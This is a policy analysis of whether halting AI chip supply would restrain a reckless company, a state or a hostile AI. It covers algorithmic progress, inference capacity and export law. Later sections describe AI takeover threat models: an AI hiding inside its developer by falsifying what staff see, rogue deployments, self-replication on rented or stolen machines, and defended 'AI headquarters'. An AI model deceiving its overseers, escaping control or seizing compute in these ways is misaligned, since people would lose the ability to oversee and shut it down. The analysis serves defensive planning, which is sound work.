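If models improved faster than their growing size and data could explain, the fitted values of a and b rose to account for the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a threefold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. Over the period the data cover, 2012 to 2023, the gains multiply to about 22,000. But the method treats all developers as equally efficient at any date, which they aren't. One critic calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

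### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Barnett puts the range of estimates for algorithmic progress at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each of about a dozen levels on an index of AI capability, Scher looked for models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the rate at which the compute requirement fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

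The average is sensitive to outliers. One level produced a rate of 30,000-fold a year and another only twofold. The 30,000-fold line begins with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. Without Grok 3 and one other large model, the average drops to 44-fold while the median stays at 16-fold, so the median is the better summary. Scher's own overall guess is 20-fold.

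Scher also compared two models from the same Chinese family, Qwen. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, did better on tests and used about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But it takes more compute to run because it writes much longer answers. An adversary short of chips would save compute in training but lose some of that saving each time it used the model.

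Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) worked out how much models within single families, such as Meta's Llama, had improved from extra compute, then attributed the rest of the industry's progress to efficiency.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Initial training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
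| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, which has produced many recent gains. Scher's figures include post-training and models distilled from stronger ones. They measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier is harder, because there is no stronger model to learn from and no proof that the goal is reachable. Benchmarks may inflate all of these numbers, since developers tune newer models to do well on them.

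### A hundredfold gain, with and without new chips

Suppose an actor needs 100 times its present effective compute to build something dangerous. If efficiency grows by a factor a each year and hardware by a factor h, then

years with frozen hardware = ln(100) / ln(a)

years with growing hardware = ln(100) / (ln(a) + ln(h))

With h at 3.3, the average growth of world compute since 2022, the results are:

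| Efficiency gain per year | Frozen hardware | Growing hardware | Delay from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | 3 months |

If hardware would have grown only 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the cut-off removes less growth, and the delays in the top and bottom rows shrink to 1.9 years and two and a half months. An adversary that needs only a tenfold gain takes half as long in every case, so the cut-off delays it by only half as much. A controller that waits until the adversary is close to its goal therefore delays it very little by cutting off its chips.

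The bottom row applies only to an adversary trying to match what somebody else has already built, because the 60-fold rate measures progress in catching up. The first two rows are a better guide for an adversary at the frontier.

### A fixed danger and a contest

Efficiency gains help everyone who can use them, including the controller's own side. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can do it. For example, training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and within two years Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the actors with the most compute also advance.

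The access effect is what matters if some fixed capability is dangerous in anyone's hands. Suppose the ability to design a pandemic virus first appears in a leading company's model, and the adversary has a hundredth of the compute used to train it. Without buying more chips, the adversary will reach the same capability in 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or in 1.1 years if it improves 60-fold. The cut-off can only delay this. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should use the delay to prepare defences. They also warn that some capabilities may favour the attacker so heavily that having a better model does little to help the defender. For example, even an excellent protein-prediction system might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a weaker one.

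A contest works differently. If both sides' algorithms improve at the same rate, the gain A cancels out of the comparison:

(C × A) / (W × A) = C / W

If the adversary's algorithms improve only as fast as everyone else's, its effective compute falls behind at the same rate as its physical compute. Suppose its rivals' hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and their algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. An adversary whose hardware isn't growing would need its efficiency to grow 7.5-fold a year to keep up. Algorithmic progress therefore barely weakens a selective cut-off in a contest, unless the adversary's progress is much faster than that of all its rivals combined.

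A ceiling on useful performance could change that. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders had little room to improve while others caught up. If the contest depended on a task like that, the leaders' extra compute would let them run more copies of their programs but not better programs. Secrecy could also change the picture, but it works against the adversary. OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. An isolated adversary may therefore improve more slowly than the leaders.

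### Do efficiency gains need growing compute?

The worked example assumes that freezing either software or hardware does not affect the other. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give good reason to doubt this. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Combined with estimates from other research, these savings accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

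The missing gains seem to come from methods that help more as a developer's compute grows. The most important is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. An early Transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023. Balancing model size and training data better multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and attribute 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes.

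On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was developers applying two inventions at ever larger scale. An actor that stopped scaling would have stopped making those gains. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, once compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop growing too.

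The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations per model, while the study's typical 2023 model used about 10²², so the main result depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also ends before reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some tests. Epoch AI also notes that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because developers used better data.

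Scale dependence may also fail to protect a controller because an actor with 1 million H100e is already working at large scale. If its chips ran for three months at a fifth of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 100,000 times as many as that typical 2023 model used. If somebody invents a successor to the Transformer that works best at large scale, this actor can get most of the benefit at once, missing only the extra benefit of growing further. Scale dependence should hold back a frozen actor with 10,000 chips much more than one with a million.

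### The software feedback loop

An adversary that cannot add to its hardware could also use AI to do algorithmic research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. This software feedback loop is the most serious challenge to a limit on chips because it requires no new chips.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. As with the chip-technology loop, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself.

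That range is enormous in practice. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The time to reach a hundredfold gain would then be:

| r | If research effort grows in step with efficiency | If research effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 270 years | More than 10,000 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 29 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 years | 6 years |

The top row describes progress that has practically stopped, so it is not a forecast. In the bottom row, the adversary gets its hundredfold gain in little more than a year with no new chips. Physical limits wouldn't prevent that gain, since Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching them, and a hundredfold gain is only two.

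*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed human staff, which is almost exactly the position of an actor under a cut-off. Research in this model consists of many different tasks, and progress on one can't make up for neglect of another. AI-driven research keeps accelerating only if AI needs less compute for the tasks it can already do and also takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Running many more copies of a mediocre AI researcher won't help if progress is held up by a decision that only the best people can make.

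The loop accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. AI seems to be taking over tasks quickly enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Efficiency is right on the borderline, at 1.07. The loop never accelerated in the simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those with the fastest. The rate of efficiency gains, which is uncertain, therefore largely determines whether the loop accelerates, as well as how much time a cut-off gains in the simple example.

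### Experiments use chips too

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments. Researchers at AI companies use a great deal of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and other work, and 10% for the final training of the models it released. Many ideas look good in a small model but fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at large scale.

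The dispute is about whether clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, so if companies can easily replace researchers with compute and vice versa, they should have bought a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but not at all if it is 0.

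Whitfill and Wu's answer depended entirely on the model. When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that a research boom on a fixed supply of chips is possible. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, their estimate fell to about zero, which suggests it isn't. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which nearly fixes the number of experiments in advance. The study helps state the question precisely but can't settle it.

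Even under the pessimistic result, an adversary would still make progress. A company at the frontier needs more compute for each experiment every year because its models keep growing. An adversary with frozen hardware would keep training models of about the same size, so it could still run as many experiments as before. Its situation would roughly match the last column of the table above, where research effort stays constant. At the central value of r, a hundredfold gain would then take 29 years instead of 2.5. Much of the case for a long cut-off against a capable adversary depends on that difference.

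Data could be another bottleneck, since today's methods need many examples of a task to train a model to do it well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating.

### What automated research adds in 2026

AI already does part of the research at the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that in one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, though people tend to overestimate such gains.

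Cunningham and colleagues use these reports for a rough test of whether the loop is already accelerating. They measure capability in points on an index from Epoch AI, and calculate that for the loop to accelerate, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold even though the assumed quadrupling is probably too high. But 9% is an average over a period of fast improvement, and the gain per point appears to be rising.

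Automated research itself uses computing power, which the productivity figures don't show. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that receives new chips every month can support that growth, but an adversary under a cut-off has a fixed stock and must take the chips away from experiments, training or other uses.

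Automating research also makes a controller's other options less effective. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would have to restrict research as well as chips, and that this is feasible partly because few people can advance the frontier. If a model can do the research, monitoring those people no longer helps much. The model can also keep making progress on chips that are only running it, without a large training run that inspectors could notice.

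According to Epoch AI's review, the compute bottleneck would probably prevent a runaway loop, but there is still about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain would take about five months.

### Copying what others publish

An adversary can use public research instead of making its own discoveries. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, gives a rough idea of how much it could gain from that research alone. The experimenters took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. The newest recipe made training 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest dataset, which consisted of more carefully filtered web pages, made it 12 times as efficient. Together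 they made training about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take ten years. That rate probably underestimates the gains from copying, because the experiment left out post-training and artificially generated data and used models too small to benefit from some of the published methods. The experiment does suggest that the most valuable thing to copy may be a dataset, which anyone can download and use without special skill.

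Finished models are even more valuable. When a developer releases a model's weights, an adversary gets the result of the training run without needing the chips to do the training, and nobody can take the weights back. In December 2026, the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed ones, so an adversary that wants a nearly up-to-date model may not need to train one.

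Algorithmic progress also reduces the number of chips an adversary needs to run a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on the prices of open models, that efficiency improves about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. If that rate continues, an adversary with 1 million H100e could after two years run as many copies of an equally capable model as 9 million H100e could have run at the start. Everyone else could run 56 times as many copies as before, because they would have the same software and their hardware would grow 2.5-fold a year.

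## Would a cut-off restrain a hostile AI that already holds a large stock of chips?

A hostile AI with 1 million H100s could run roughly 20 million copies of a capable model without receiving another chip. A cut-off would make it hard for the AI to run many more. Whether that restrains the AI depends on how it holds its chips and whether it needs more of them to carry out its plans.

### How many copies can a fixed stock run?

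A short formula gives the number of copies:

copies = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) / (operations per token × tokens per second)

If each H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 20% of that capacity on useful work, a million of them do 2 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. To write one token, a model needs about two operations for each parameter it uses for that token (its "active" parameters). A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the chips can write 1 billion tokens a second. That is enough to run 20 million copies at once, each writing 50 tokens a second.

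The speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is roughly the H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic would double it. Utilisation and model size are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% and 50 to 300 billion active parameters for GPT-5.

| Change to the assumptions | Copies on 1 million H100s |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million |
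| 5% utilisation | 5 million |
| 30% utilisation | 30 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 6.7 million |
| 50 billion active parameters | 40 million |
| 5% utilisation and 300 billion parameters | 1.7 million |
| 30% utilisation and 50 billion parameters | 60 million |

The formula leaves out memory. Chips have to read the model's weights from memory for every token, which is efficient only if one reading serves many copies. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled both effects for a large open model running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Scaled to 1 million H100e, its results imply about 50 million copies if each request contains 8,000 tokens, 15 million at 25,000 tokens and 1.25 million at 128,000. An AI carrying out long plans has to work with a lot of text at once, so the lowest figure may be the most relevant.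 It could still be too high, because the open model takes less arithmetic to run than the one in the example.

Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy of an AI model writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, 18 times as many. But AI often needs more tokens than a person for the same task. On software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, 20 million copies would do as much work in a day as 11 to 110 million people, though only on tasks the model could do.

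In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. He expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Would that be enough to defeat humanity?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that hostile AIs no smarter than people could win because there would be so many of them. He starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* gives the underlying estimates of about 10³⁰ operations to train a human-level AI and 10¹⁴ a second to run it. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320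 million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money, buy or rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto it. Karnofsky thinks their number might quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky's figures require far more than 1 million H100s. At 20% utilisation, running 320 million such copies at once would take about 160 million H100s, roughly three times the world's total at the end of 2026. One million H100s could run 2 million copies, about the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. To reach his figures, an AI with a million chips would need either much more hardware, which a cut-off would deny it, or much better software.

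Karnofsky thinks the AI could become dangerous with fewer than hundreds of millions of copies. In the essay, a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house enough AIs to make money, recruit human allies and develop biological weapons. A cut-off would come too late if a few million copies can design a pandemic virus, but it would slow them down if they have to outproduce the world's armies, because they would need factories, robots and more computers.

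Karnofsky argues that the AIs would set up an "AI headquarters" to stop people from switching off their servers. They could run servers and factories there without interference. Human allies might rent the site for them, or a government might agree to protect it. Once the headquarters had enough weapons, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

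Even an AI with a well-defended headquarters would need electricity and spare parts. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. An AI that is not yet self-sufficient, in the sense Ajeya Cotra gave the term in Asterisk, has a strong reason to keep people alive and working for it. It could still do enormous harm, but it would depend on human workers, who might refuse to cooperate.

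### Why training takes so many more chips than running

Training takes more chips because the model has to process an enormous amount of text in a reasonable time. Each token of training data takes about six operations per active parameter, three times as many as writing a token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training the example model on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³). At the same 20% utilisation, that would take 100 days on about 10,000 H100s.

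By contrast, one running copy uses only a twentieth of an H100's useful arithmetic. But the smallest workable cluster has to hold all the model's weights, and at one terabyte, the size of the top open models, these would fill the memory of 13 H100s. Those 13 chips could run many copies at once.

An adversary with 1,000 H100s could run about 20,000 copies of the example model, but would need nearly three years to train another model of the same size. If it couldn't get more chips, it would have to improve the model it had or steal a better one. An adversary with 1 million H100s could train ten frontier models at once, even if each required 100,000 chips, the top of Barnett's range.

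Barnett argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, governments can no longer rely on preventing large training runs, which is easier than controlling the chips that could run the model. They would have to control those chips and watch even small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Developers spread many copies across machines during ordinary training and save many intermediate versions. Someone might also have copied the weights before the authorities began watching.

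A production limit does very little at that stage. It can't stop the AI from running its first thousand copies, because a few hundred existing chips would be enough, but it can make much larger numbers harder to reach. Barnett mentions a RAND report on more extreme measures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail. Some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

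### An AI in control of its developer's data centres

An AI that took over a leading developer's computers would start with a very large stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The AI would need new chips to replace failures, perhaps a tenth of the stock each year, and to expand the stock. If OpenAI's compute would otherwise quadruple again in 2026, a cut-off at the start of the year would deny an AI in control of its chips about 5 million additional H100e.

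A cut-off would be a serious loss to a hostile AI, but people would have to know to impose it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might falsify what people see, so that they appeared to be working for the company while using its servers for their own plans. The company would then keep ordering chips for them. The AIs wouldn't need to use most of the servers. One per cent of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run roughly 350,000 copies of the example model. A discrepancy of that size might be hard to notice in a company that runs thousands of experiments.

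METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" early in 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Once people discover the takeover, disconnecting the chips is faster and more complete than stopping deliveries. Disconnecting them should be easier where the developer rents its computers. An AI in control of OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems would also have to prevent Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies from turning off machines they own. At a company such as Meta, which owns most of its chips, fewer outsiders could turn them off.

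A cut-off would therefore be most useful in a standoff, when everyone knows that the AI is hostile but nobody can safely disconnect it. It might have threatened an attack, or a government might be protecting it. Refusing to ship chips would be much less dangerous than bombing a data centre. The AI would keep its millions of copies, but to get many more it would have to negotiate, smuggle chips or build its own factories. Building leading-edge factories would probably take years, even with very capable AI.

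### An AI spread over rented or stolen machines

A model that had escaped its developer would own no large data centre and would have to find machines a few at a time.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argues that such an AI could spread like a virus that people would never fully eradicate. It would copy itself to a rented server, earn the rent and use the surplus to rent another. Segerie supposes that a chip costs $1 an hour. If one chip serves 20 copies, as in the earlier calculation, each copy has to earn only 5 cents an hour. One reply to Segerie's post points out that companies would be selling the same kind of AI labour. Their competition would lower the price of AI services and raise the price of computers until little profit remained for an escaped AI, though it might still earn more from crime than from legal work.

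Another reply is that escaped AIs at around human level probably wouldn't matter much. They would live at the fringes of society and have to evade constant attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less computing power. Those who disagree expect them to steal both the computing power and the better models. One suggests that a good enough hacker could control more than 90% of the internet, and so have more computing power than the companies. But most machines on the internet don't contain AI chips, so this greatly overstates how many useful copies of an AI the hacker could run.

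Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, takes a position between the two. Wijk doubts that the authorities could completely eliminate AIs of about human ability, because many chips around the world are untracked. The AIs could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, set up fake start-ups to order data-centre chips and install them in ordinary office buildings. If they worked in hundreds of separate cells, discovering one would not necessarily expose the rest. Police have found human insurgents and hacker networks very hard to eliminate for similar reasons.

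But Wijk also thinks the world could cut these AIs off from most of the AI chip supply, and that their position would worsen as people took more care over producing newer, better chips. Wijk doesn't claim they could get 5% of the world's chips or compete with well-funded companies.

This is probably right about escaped AIs' share of computing power, which is good news for anyone who fears that they will overtake the leading developers. But even a small share could run a large number of them. The 1 million H100e in the example was 5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and even 1% would have been enough for 4 million copies.

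*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, has 100,000 escaped AIs by November 2026 and about 1 million by April 2027. Its author doesn't expect more than a few million, because the models are too large for the hardware the AIs can get. At the efficiency of a large data centre, 1 million copies of the example model would need only 50,000 H100s, about 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. Scattered machines would be less efficient, but perhaps still workable. Wijk estimated that 20 servers with eight H100s each, joined by fairly slow connections, could run a model of 10 trillion parameters at about 15,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 300 copies, though Wijk called the speed of the connections borderline.

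A selective cut-off is hard to apply to such an AI because suppliers have no delivery address to block. It buys second-hand chips, rents under false names and moves when a cloud company closes its account. Denying it new supply would require checks on every buyer of AI chips as well as on cloud customers. A general halt would also deny escaped AIs new chips, but it would stop the companies trying to contain them from growing. Similarly, according to one reply to Segerie, escaped AIs might overtake the leading companies if those companies slowed down for safety.

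### A reckless company with its own clusters

A company is the easiest of these adversaries to cut off, because it has a known identity, a bank account and fixed premises. But one company can still control a lot of hardware. SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, mostly in its own two data centres in Memphis, and planned to expand the newer one to about 1.4 million H100e. If a company in that position lost its suppliers, it would lose most of its planned growth, and it would soon fall far behind its rivals if their compute kept quadrupling each year.

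Whether a cut-off protects anyone depends on the company's plan. If the company is reckless because it wants to win a race, a cut-off removes much of its chance of winning, and its investors may give up. But a cut-off may not stop a company that is close to training something dangerous, because its 615,000 H100e is already several times what a frontier training run needs.

The company could also get more compute for research by turning away its customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025. A company with the same split could double its research compute almost at once. It would lose its revenue, so it probably couldn't continue for long, but it might need only a few months.

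It could also lease somebody else's cluster. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's older data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of the newer one for up to $15 billion a year. That is an ordinary commercial deal, but it shows how much computing power can change hands without a fab making any new chips. A controller that stopped TSMC's deliveries to a reckless company would also have to stop leases, second-hand sales and mergers.

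### Chips that other people own

An adversary can also take chips by force or fraud. A hostile AI might hack into data centres, and a state might seize those on its own territory. A limit on production doesn't prevent either, and there are many chips to take. At the end of 2025, probably more than half of the world's AI compute was in use outside the five largest AI developers, and some of its owners surely have weak security.

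The model of a cut-off can include theft. If an adversary takes a fraction s of everyone else's compute, the ratio of its compute to theirs becomes

new ratio = (C/W + s) / (1 − s)

where C/W is the ratio before the theft. In the earlier example, with everyone else's stock growing 2.5-fold a year, two years without deliveries cut the actor's ratio from 6.7% to 1.1%. If the actor then takes a tenth of everyone else's chips, its ratio jumps to 12.3%, nearly twice where it started.

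A selective cut-off makes theft more rewarding over time. Stealing a tenth of everyone else's stock would yield 1.5 million H100e at the start and about 9.4 million after two years. Under a general halt, it would still yield 1.5 million or less after two years. This is a good reason to use some of the time a selective cut-off gains to secure data centres.

A hacker can use someone else's chips only until the owner notices, so the hacker has to either use little enough of a cluster to avoid detection or finish before anyone reacts. A state that physically holds a data centre doesn't have this problem, though it would need electricity, technicians and spare parts to keep the chips running.

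A hostile model may not need to steal anything if people have already chosen to use it. Karnofsky expects companies to install AI systems throughout the economy because they are profitable, perhaps including systems that control robots and weapons. Developers don't control all the chips that run their models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute might be about 25% higher if it included the copies of its models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. A cut-off aimed at the developer wouldn't reach chips like these, so if the model turned out to be hostile, its customers would have to stop using it.

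### When a cut-off would matter

A cut-off restrains an adversary only if the harm it plans takes more computing power than it can already use. Rough figures for several activities, on the assumptions above, are:

| Activity | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Running the first copies of a one-terabyte model | 13 |
| Training the example model in 100 days | 10,000 |
| Running 1 million copies of it | 50,000 |
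| Running 20 million copies of it | 1 million |
| Matching everyone else in the cut-off model | 15 million, rising each year |
| Running Karnofsky's 320 million copies | 160 million |

An adversary with 1 million H100s can already do any one of the first four. If a few thousand expert copies could cause a catastrophe, a cut-off would have to come while the adversary still had only hundreds of chips. If the adversary has to outnumber human workers or overtake every other AI developer, even 1 million chips would leave it far short, and a cut-off could hold it there for some time. Better software would lower all the figures for running and training models, so a stock that is too small this year may be large enough next year.

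The controller also has to know whom to cut off. A company, or an AI that has openly seized a data centre, is easy to identify, but an AI hiding inside its developer is very hard to identify because every new delivery looks like normal business. Halting deliveries to everyone is better suited to a hidden AI because the controller doesn't have to identify it, but every company would have to go without new chips in case one of them has been compromised.

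Finally, other people have to use the time to protect themselves with AI systems they can trust. Karnofsky argues that competing AIs would not keep one another in check if they cooperated against people. The same objection applies to a selective cut-off, because everyone else's growing stock of chips helps the defenders only if the models running on it work for them. If the world's companies all used the same hostile model, or different models that cooperated with it, every new chip would give the adversary more computing power. A general halt would then be safer, and the defenders would have to rely on people and on older models they had good reason to trust.

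## Who could impose a cut-off, how quickly, and could the adversary prevent it?

The United States could order companies to stop supplying AI chips to a foreign adversary within days. The adversary's computing power would keep growing for about three months while it installed chips that had already arrived. An adversary with its own fabs would take longer to stop, and the Netherlands and Japan would have to help. A cut-off is most likely to fail if the adversary is an American company or has influence in Washington, because the American government holds most of the legal powers needed to impose one.

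### Five ways to cut the supply

| Action | Who decides | Main legal power | Delay before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop shipments of finished chips | United States | American export licences | About 3 months |
| Withhold packaging or HBM | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | American foreign direct product rule; local export permits | 3–8 months, plus any stockpile |
| Refuse wafer orders | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | American foreign direct product rule; local export permits | At least 6–7 months |
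| End service and spare parts for machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Each country's export licences | 3–7 months after the machines fail |
| Refuse new machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Each country's export licences | More than a year |

The delays are rough estimates based on how long chips take to make and put into use. An average fab takes three to four months to finish a 7 nm wafer. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is finished five months after work on its memory begins and enters use three months after it is sold.

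How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends heavily on what happens to work in progress. If a foundry refuses new orders but finishes the old ones, the adversary gets several more months of chips. A government that wanted a fast cut-off would therefore also forbid delivery of wafers and memory already in production. A stockpile can add far more time. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM is lasting about two years.

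Ending service affects only an adversary that has its own fabs. Once a lithography machine fails, wafers that still need it are stuck, but those that have passed that stage can still become chips.

Refusing to supply new machines is the slowest option, and it limits growth in production without reducing current output. For example, Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning, should receive its first EUV machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, but volume production is not planned until the third quarter of 2028.

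### What the law allows

The most powerful legal tool is the American foreign direct product rule. It lets the United States control goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced fab uses American machines, and most chip designers use American software, so the rule can cover a chip that never enters the United States. The US government used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

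The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, without first publishing a rule. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China this way in April 2025.

Taiwan can restrict exports under its own Foreign Trade Act, which requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities". In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers for which exporters need a permit. ASML needs a Dutch government licence to export its EUV machines and its more advanced DUV machines. The United States could claim control over many of these machines too, because they contain American parts. But when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

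Export law, however, covers only sales to foreign countries and foreign buyers, so it gives Washington no power to stop Nvidia from delivering chips to an American company in Texas. The president might try the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct scarce goods towards national defence. But Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for the military, and a company that lost its chips would surely sue. The government would probably need a new law to have clear power to cut off a reckless American developer.

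### Switching off machines from a distance

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) reports that ASML can disable EUV machines after delivering them. American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to TSMC's machines if China invaded. ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could switch them off remotely, and the Netherlands simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

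The full report, republished by TechCentral, describes two ways to stop EUV machines. The machines need regular servicing and updates, and ASML can use the same access to force a shutdown. They also need so much maintenance that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable".

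The evidence for a remote shutdown is thin. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment (see also South China Morning Post, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). Nobody has publicly demonstrated a shutdown. Bloomberg's report mentions only EUV machines, so it doesn't show that ASML could switch off the DUV machines China already owns.

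An owner who expected a shutdown could disconnect the machines from outside networks, but would still need spare parts. TSMC does some of its own routine maintenance under a joint service contract, so its engineers might keep the machines running a little longer than a less experienced owner could.
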